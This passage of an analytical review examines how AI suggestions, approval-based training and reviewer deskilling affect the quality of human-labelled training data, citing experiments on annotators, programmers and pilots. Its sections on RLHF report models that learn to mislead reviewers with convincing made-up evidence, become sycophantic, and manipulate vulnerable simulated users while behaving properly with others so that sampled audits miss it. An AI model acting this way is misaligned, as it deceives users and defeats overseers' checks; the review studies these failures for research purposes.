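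Participants who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. The participants who had not taken that survey, more than half of the total, performed like those who favoured AI, so annotators hired in the usual way may also be less critical of AI suggestions. The quality of the first three suggestions made no difference, so participants apparently did not become more careful after a run of errors.

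Half of the participants were paid £1.95 and could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a better incentive might work, but money cannot help people who do not understand the rule they must apply. In a separate split, half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so more errors survived. Beck and colleagues emphasise this harm, but these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics.

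Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how many mistakes people would have made reading the tables on their own. It does show that people can approve a model's wrong label, and that they often do for some kinds of error.

### User approvals and accepted code

A user who posts a photo with its suggested tag turns model output into a record of apparent human judgement, as does a maintainer who merges an agent's code. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2 relied on merges as such a record, and others can use Midjourney users' picks or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer in the same way.

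These approvals are harder to interpret than the labels in Beck and colleagues' experiment, because there is usually no answer key and nobody was asked to look for errors. A user who likes an answer's tone and overlooks a wrong date clicks the same button as one who checked the date. Similarly, a reviewer may merge a change after an hour of reading or without reading it at all.

In the simple model of review, the reviewer accepts 90% of correct items and 30% of wrong ones, which triples the odds that an accepted item is correct. Suppose maintainers read only a fifth of changes that carefully and merge the rest unread. They would then accept 98% of correct changes and 86% of wrong ones, and the odds that an accepted change is correct would rise by only 14%. If each retraining caused the same loss as before, the steady state would fall from 85% correct output to about 18%.

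This example is deliberately harsh. Maintainers rejected nearly four in ten of the agents' pull requests in one sample described earlier, so they do not approve everything, and automatic tests catch some errors that nobody reads. But if a training set records only the merge, the developer cannot distinguish the fifth that somebody read carefully from the rest, and so cannot give that fifth more weight, even though it contains the useful information.

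### Why undeclared model output is harder to handle

When a developer knows that data are synthetic, it can limit their share of the training mix, check them more strictly, or delete them if the model that produced them turns out to be faulty. It cannot do any of this with undeclared model output until it identifies the data, and its calculations about the rest of the mix are wrong too.

Take the guarantee by Bertrand and colleagues, which in the ideal case requires less than half as much synthetic data as real data. If the developer counts $\lambda$ synthetic items for every item it believes to be real, but a share $h$ of the supposedly real items came from models, the true ratio is

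$$\lambda_{\text{true}}=\frac{\lambda+h}{1-h}$$

A developer with a planned ratio of 0.25 seems to be well within the limit. If 24% of its "real" data came from models, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for web pages in general, the true ratio is about 0.64 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the model may still be stable. Taori and Hashimoto's bound also rises. If people provide half of the new labels, bias can grow to $2\delta$. If a third of those supposedly human labels actually came from the model, bias can grow to $3\delta$.

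*SynthSentry* argues that keeping real data alongside synthetic data protects against collapse only if developers can tell the two apart. That is too strong for developers that simply accumulate data, because what they collected before 2022 is largely human-written and they can keep it without classifying it. But to control the proportions of real and synthetic data, they do need to tell the two apart in text written since then.

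Developers often check data quality by giving the same item to several annotators and treating agreement as a sign that the label is right. Model suggestions can raise agreement while making the labels less accurate. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with 80% accuracy. All three agree on 52% of items, and the majority is right on about 90%. If all three instead accept the suggestions of one model that is also 80% accurate, they agree on every item, but the majority is right on only 80%. Beck and colleagues warn of this effect and cite earlier research in which people who corrected suggested labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch.

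Adding annotators does not solve the problem. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the judgements of $n$ annotators reduces error only as much as averaging those of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five annotators are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under two.

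## Whether people who work with AI lose the skill to check it

When annotators all follow the same model, each adds little to the others' work, so their labels are only as good as the judgement each can still exercise without the model. Many authors call any decline in that judgement deskilling, but the word covers four problems with different remedies.

Suppose a maintainer merges the leap-day fix despite its wrong renewal date. There are several possible reasons.

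- She used to check date calculations herself, hasn't done so for two years, and no longer knows what to look for. An acquired skill has faded.
- She joined the project when agents already wrote this kind of code, and never learned to check it. Some medical educators call this never-skilling.
- She knows what to look for, but this is her sixtieth pull request of the afternoon and she overlooks the date. Her attention has lapsed.
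- She could find the error but doesn't look, because the agent is usually right or because nobody rewards her for looking. She is withholding effort.

Each of these raises her false acceptance rate, and a developer who sees only her approvals can't tell them apart. Testing her without AI, when she is rested and has a reason to do well, would narrow down the cause.

| What has happened | Result of such a test | What could reverse it |
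|---|---|---|
| An acquired skill has faded | Poor, though earlier results were good | Retraining, usually quicker than learning the first time |
| The skill was never acquired | Poor, with no better results in the past | Training from the beginning |
| Attention has lapsed | Good | A rest or shorter sessions |
| Effort is withheld | Good | A rule that enforces checking, or a reward for accuracy |

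Reviewers who can still check but don't bother aren't deskilled in the strict sense, but they can lose the skill over time. A maintainer who doesn't bother to check dates for two years gets no practice at it, and a rule that then requires her to check may come too late.

### Bainbridge's argument about supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its human supervisors need. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

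Watching an automated plant is difficult because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over is also difficult, since manual skills decline without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so they lose that knowledge too when they stop. And they have to take over when something unusual is going wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant still rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never ran it that way. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

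Research on pilots supports part of the argument. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a working paper on measuring what people retain from working with AI, cites Stephen Casner and colleagues' study of flying skills in automated cockpits. Skills that pilots rarely practised had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures.

A reviewer of training data judges item after item, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who may go for months without intervening. But the reviewer stops practising how to produce the answer, for example by writing the code or reading the figure from the table. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies to reviewers only to the extent that people must keep doing a task to stay good at checking it.

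### Studies that measure checking

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some centres use software that points out suspicious spots. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the software before and after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. If a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong items declined in the same proportion, the share of wrong items they accept would rise from 30% to about 45%.

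The study is observational, and as Trattner points out, comparing before and after does not separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. For example, the patients or the doctors' workload may have been different. The two rates also do not show what kind of decline it was. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully because they were used to software that searched with them.

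A four-week study of misinformation comes closer to separating these possibilities. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged items before, during and immediately after conversations with an AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items they judged alone right after each conversation had fallen by 15.3 points. Their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly.

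If participants' skill had faded, they should also have done worse before the conversations, so a lapse of attention or effort fits this pattern better. Most of the decline came from participants accepting more fake items. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants who had learned to trust the AI became less vigilant. The study had no comparison group working without AI for the four weeks, so other causes, such as boredom with the task, could have contributed.

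To avoid confusing a missing tool with a missing skill, Trattner proposes measuring two quantities. In simplified form, with $Y$ as accuracy on claims that the person has not seen before, they are

$$\text{ETE}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{later}}(\text{practice with AI})-Y_{\text{later}}(\text{comparison activity})\big]$$

$$\text{TRC}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{now}}(\text{with AI})-Y_{\text{now}}(\text{without AI})\big]$$

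The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) compares groups that spent the practice period differently and then, after a delay, took the same test without AI. The tool-removal cost (TRC) is the immediate advantage of having the tool. In an invented example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later score 70% unaided, while people who did not practise score 60%. Having the AI available adds 20 points. Practice with AI taught people as much as ordinary practice did, but anyone who saw only the 20-point drop when they lost the AI might call it deskilling.

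The paper also reports a study in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another had to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources. After about eight days, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims with evidence but no AI. The estimate favoured the group that had seen the verdict first over the group that had judged first, but it was too uncertain to show that either approach preserved more skill or to rule out a difference. Every group had practised, so the study can't show whether anyone's skill rose or fell.

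#### Programmers who learned a new library

Finding errors in code is close to what a maintainer does with an agent's pull request. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this skill in 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors).

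The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as 17%, though it is 15.4% of the available points. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest, plausibly, that this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. They had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

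Screen recordings showed that participants had used the assistant in very different ways.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
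| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who relied on the AI for checking did worst, which is worrying for reviewers who work the same way. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been struggling from the start.

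Nobody in this experiment had the skill beforehand, so the result is about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. Even among participants with seven or more years of programming experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average than those who used it.

### Studies that measure doing

Most trials test whether people can solve problems unaided, not whether they can spot someone else's mistakes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 participants, and analysed data from 1,058 of them. The AI groups worked on a series of problems with an assistant that could give them the right answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The other groups worked without AI throughout.

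| Final three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by asking the AI for the answers. The second experiment screened participants with a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

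Participants earned a flat fee and lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so skipping a problem is a direct sign of withheld effort. Leaving out the skipped problems narrows the gaps between the AI groups and the others but does not close them. The AI groups solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others, then 79% compared with 83%, and 83% compared with 90%. Low effort may also explain some of the remaining gaps, because people can attempt a problem half-heartedly. People are unlikely to forget fractions after ten minutes with an assistant, and Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes how long people expect a task to take, so that unaided work feels harder. They tested participants only immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect would have lasted an hour.

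In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well before the AI was available, but participants chose how to use it, so differences in motivation could explain part of the gap.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an AI assistant in a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the results. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot improved performance on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of solutions, improved practice performance by 127%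 and left no detectable deficit in the exam. The same model thus had different effects depending on how much of the work it left to the student.

Longer studies of ordinary chatbots had similar results. According to Fan, André Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means. Trattner cites a working paper by David Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores, though the study was not a randomised trial.

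Trials of this kind compare AI users with people who practised without AI. A lower score among the AI users means that they learned less, or tried less hard, than they would have without it, not that they became worse than they were before.

### Trials that found no harm, or a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool, and they mostly used ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56.3% of the answers right. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

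Part of the first gain may come from cheating, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain. Students with AI also spent less of the fixed-length session writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, they might have used the time saved for something else, and the researchers do not claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

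The test covered facts and concepts that an AI can explain well, whereas the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to learn a procedure, which may be why the results differ. A reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge. An annotator who asks a chatbot to explain a reporting rule may apply it better afterwards, but a maintainer who has the chatbot find every bug may not get better at finding them.

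Contractor and Reyes also combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for learners, and gains from those in which it coached them. The average therefore depends on which designs researchers happened to test, and is weak evidence of how AI affects reviewers.

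Other trials detected no loss of skill. Trattner reports that Sheer Karny and colleagues (2024) tested people on a task requiring a series of decisions. AI improved their results while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any extra learning afterwards, though they could have missed a small effect.

In two experiments with logic puzzles, participants had to put six objects in the right order, first alone, then with optional AI help that lost them points, and finally alone again. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points were deducted for help. Between the first and last stages, participants who had no AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with a large deduction and 1.32 for those with a small one. The evidence for a difference between the small-deduction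 group and the group without AI is weak, because it was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. In the last stage the groups were equally accurate, but the small-deduction group took longer. Across all participants, improvement was related to how much of the time they worked on their own, and not to how often they asked for help.

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared AI users with non-users who had similar first scores. People who had asked the AI for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly on their own, against 4.99 for the matched non-users. Lighter users did about as well as their matched non-users, averaging 4.95 against 4.61. Matching on the first score can't remove every difference between the groups, because people who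 were losing interest may have asked for more help and also learned less.

This problem affects much of the evidence that AI's effect depends on how people use it. Fan notes that a few trials randomly assigned the type of assistance, but none in the review assigned how much of the thinking people did. People seem likely to keep or build a skill when they go on doing the mental work themselves. The trial by Bastani and colleagues best supports this, because it changed the assistant and did not depend on students' choices.

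### Annotators who improved with practice

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied people who label training data. The 25 annotators, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, read AI-generated dialogues and marked which of 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, each one contained. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 more, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

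By the second round, annotators rated themselves as more competent and more confident, and they took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6. The faster pace could come from skill or from familiarity, since they had seen the texts before. Nobody had established the correct labels, so the study can't show directly that accuracy improved. Agreement between annotators on the techniques did not change significantly, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

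The researchers then used the early and late labels to train models. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, a DeepSeek model scored 0.521 with early labels and 0.536 with late ones, on a measure of overlap with the labels in the test set. Fine-tuning a small Llama model produced an even smaller gain. The same annotators had labelled the test set between the two rounds, after a session that clarified the instructions. These small gains could reflect improved competence, but the late labels may match the test set better simply because both followed that session.

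Still, the result fits Bainbridge's argument, because these annotators had to judge every text themselves, which gave them practice. The study doesn't cover people who start from a model's suggestion, who can anchor on the suggested label instead of making their own judgement.

### How far this applies to people who label training data

The findings carry over best to programmers whose merges become training data. Maintainers debug and read code when they review it, and even experienced maintainers regularly have new libraries to learn. Those who leave that learning to an agent could end up approving code they were never able to check. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents than with their chat assistant, because users of an agent don't have to work out what to ask. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment did not test it. The experiment also covered a single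 session, while maintainers have months to learn a library and colleagues to correct them.

Developers also hire specialists, such as doctors who grade a model's medical answers. These specialists rely on skills from their main jobs and may lose those skills there, however well the developer organises the labelling. The colonoscopy study is the most relevant evidence for this group because it concerns trained professionals detecting something that is easy to miss. But searching moving images is very different from grading a written answer, and a single observational study is weak evidence for a general claim about experts.

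Crowd workers often learn the rules of a task from its instructions and may do it for only a few days. They have little task-specific skill to lose, so the more likely problems are that they never learn the rules or don't try hard. Liu and colleagues' results on effort should apply fairly well to these workers. The participants came from Prolific, where researchers also recruit people for labelling and grading, and had no financial reason to try hard.

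Rules against using AI may not work well for this group. In the first pilot for the study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Few labelling projects are likely to record every worker's screen.

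The study of health claims, the trials of Liu and colleagues and both puzzle experiments left out an essential part of a reviewer's job, which is catching errors. The AI's answers were correct by design, so participants lost nothing by trusting it. Mistakes might keep reviewers more alert than these participants were, although in the earlier experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people did not become more careful after a run of wrong suggestions at the start.

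None of these studies tested annotators without AI, before and after months of using it, to measure the change in their false acceptance rate. The strongest evidence is that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and that some then try less hard. The risk is therefore greatest for new reviewers and for skills that established reviewers have yet to learn. It is much less certain that established reviewers lose skills they already have, and those who still form their own judgement before seeing the model's may lose little or even improve.

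## Output that is harder to judge, and reviewers who come to agree with it

In relative weakening, a reviewer keeps her skill but lets more errors through because the output has become harder to judge. Suppose a maintainer has ten minutes for each pull request, can read 100 lines carefully in that time, and spots 90% of the errors in the lines she reads. She has a 10% chance of missing any given error in a ten-line function, but a 91% chance in a thousand-line change, because she reads only a tenth of the code. If the longer change contains five errors, she has about a 38% chance of finding at least one. When she does, she will probably find only one and send the change back with the other four still in it.

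These numbers are invented. A good reviewer would do better than they suggest by going straight to the risky parts, but worse when the error lies in how two distant parts interact. A test on ten-line functions would show no decline, because she is as good at those as ever. More time would solve the problem in this example, but training can also make wrong output harder to recognise without making it longer.

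### What training on approval teaches

A reward model repeats its reviewers' mistakes, so a language model can raise its score either by being right more often or by making mistakes that reviewers miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much the second happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The 35 reviewers in the first task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten in the other were students with Python experience. All reviewers earned more for correct verdicts.

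RLHF made the models' output more likely to win approval, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely more likely to be correct. The reviewers got worse at judging it:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong output accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from chatbot users' preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
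| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance. Lost skill can't explain this, because the same people judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because reviewers used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

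The change was in the output. The earlier model's arguments sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, while the later model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often, so the flaw was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

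The models were small and from 2023, and reviewers with more time might have caught more mistakes. The programming reward also came from tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the reviewers agreed with one another, but the leap-day fix passes this kind of check too. The experiment is still the most direct evidence of relative weakening, because it held the reviewers constant and changed only the model.

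### Agreement with the user

An easy way for a model to win approval is to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in preference data from Anthropic that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

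Like repeated selection, RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a large one. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common, and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward model then gives that answer a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.2$. RLHF with a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

$$e^{0.2/\beta}$$

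At $\beta=0.1$ this is about 7.4, so the trained model agrees with the user 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how biased comparisons lead to an amplified bias in the model. It notes that earlier evidence for this process is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

Newer measurements suggest that approval only partly explains sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase came, unexpectedly, in a further stage that rewarded verifiably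 correct answers, where the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with the user's stated opinion rose from 82% to 93.5%.

This doesn't clear approval entirely, because example answers distilled from another chatbot can pass on sycophancy which that chatbot learned from raters.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain some of the conflicting results by separating how strongly a user's claim pushes a model towards an answer from whether the model changes its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models and added a claim such as "I think the answer is B". A model changes its answer only if the push is at least as large as its original answer's lead. A model that is surer of its answers therefore changes fewer of them, even if the claim pushes it just as strongly. Every model that had only been pretrained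 already deferred to claims, as measured by the push, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from an unreliable source.

In conversation, by contrast, pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often. Two of those versions had been fine-tuned on example answers but had no preference training, so preference training isn't necessary for this behaviour.

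Yang and colleagues found the opposite on one measure, where the pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than their successors. But their test used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations, so the two studies may have measured different things. The style of training also matters. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief.

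For review, the origin of a model's sycophancy matters less than which errors it causes. A sycophantic model tends to agree with a reviewer's false beliefs, and she is least likely to question answers that match her beliefs.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train directly on user reactions such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose feedback rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who checked a random sample of conversations would find almost nothing wrong. Simulated users may be easier to read than real ones, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish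 how often it does.

Real users seem to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Sycophantic answers also increased users' trust in the model and their preference for it, according to the summary of this work in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Ratings from such users would reward further sycophancy. The experiments also suggest a different problem, that talking to a sycophantic model may change the people who rate it.

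### How people pick up a model's judgement

If a reviewer's standard for acceptable output shifts towards what models produce, she will approve more of their output while judging as carefully and consistently as before.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed such a shift in a laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Like the model that labelled every health worker a nurse, it became more accurate by favouring the more common answer. When they trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more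 sad" every time.

A new group of 50 people then did the task. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer to the same faces, and could then change their mind. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% at the start to 61% in the last round. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's, so they were not copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift. When participants believed that the classifier was a person, the shift was smaller, reaching 55% in the last round.

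The same process can improve judgement. In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points, and by roughly 5 in a longer repeat. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size.

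The faces and dots had right answers, but participants could learn them only from the program, so it was reasonable for them to treat it as a teacher. A maintainer, by contrast, hears from users when code breaks, which should limit how far she follows a model, but someone who rates essays may get no such correction. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts, and half-second impressions of faces may be easier to shift than a programmer's idea of good code.

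### Do experts' standards drift?

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) examined whether expert judgement changes over time. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in their own fields in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would return.

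Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence of drift, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The study shows more clearly that experts are inconsistent. Their two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately, and an individual's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that her opinion had changed.

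The idea whose rating rose was the human one, so the result also does not show experts coming to prefer what models write. The AI ideas may have made the human idea look better by comparison, or participants may have become familiar with the questionnaire, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Their method of having each person rate one unchanged idea in both rounds is more useful than their estimate. Before the second round, they tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first round's ratings, and the newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged idea's ratings rose by more. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without the repeated idea, nobody would have had reason to doubt the gain, although one repeated idea per person is a noisy measure and a real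 gain of 0.29 is still possible.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The section on review as a filter described a model converging to a reviewer's fixed beliefs. If the reviewer also learns from the model, the reviewer's beliefs change too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

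In their mathematical model, $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new noisy measurement. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them, and the users treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If

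$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

the group is certain to miss the truth, and otherwise it converges to the truth. The reason is double counting. New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but above the threshold the recycled evidence grows by a constant factor every round, so chance errors from the first few rounds outweigh everything that people observe later.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so large groups won't necessarily lock in. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users also work against lock-in, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces balance.

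They also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each person held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topic, so little could have stopped them from converging.

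The real-world evidence comes from about 840,000 conversations with GPT models on one website over a year. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Other measures gave mixed results. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis of the most active users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

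Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occur. A new version may be better at different tasks, which would change what people ask about when it is released without changing what they believe. The hypothesis has a clear mechanism but little direct support so far.

### When agreement rises from 70% to 90%

Suppose a model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer records her verdict on each after seeing the model's answer. At first she agrees with the model on 70% of items, and a year later on 90%. The developer wants to know whether the increase is a good sign.

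If the reviewer is right with chance $r$, the model is right with chance $m$, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with chance

$$rm+(1-r)(1-m)$$

If the reviewer was 95% accurate at the start, 70% agreement means the model was about 72% accurate. The rise in agreement to 90% has at least three possible explanations.

- The model has improved to about 94% accuracy, and the reviewer is as good as before.
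- The model is still 72% accurate, but the reviewer now judges only a third of the items for herself and accepts the model's answer on the rest. Her verdicts are then about 80% accurate.
- The model is still 72% accurate, and the reviewer judges every item for herself but has adopted many of the model's standards. Since she differs from it on only 10% of items, she can be at most 82% accurate.

Agreement rises when a reviewer relies on the model to make up for what she no longer knows. Losing skill would not raise agreement by itself, because a reviewer who had lost all her skill and guessed independently would agree with the model half the time.

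To tell the explanations apart, the developer needs items whose correct answers were established independently of both the model and the reviewer. The developer should mix these into the reviewer's usual work, some with the earlier model's answers and some with the current model's. For some of them, the reviewer should commit to an answer before she sees the model's, as participants did in the experiments with faces and dots.

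| What has changed | Model's accuracy | Reviewer's own answers, given first | Share of the model's errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has improved | Higher | As accurate as before | Unchanged |
| Its errors are harder to see | Unchanged | As accurate as before | Lower for the current model, unchanged for the earlier one |
| She has stopped checking | Unchanged | As accurate as before | Lower for both |
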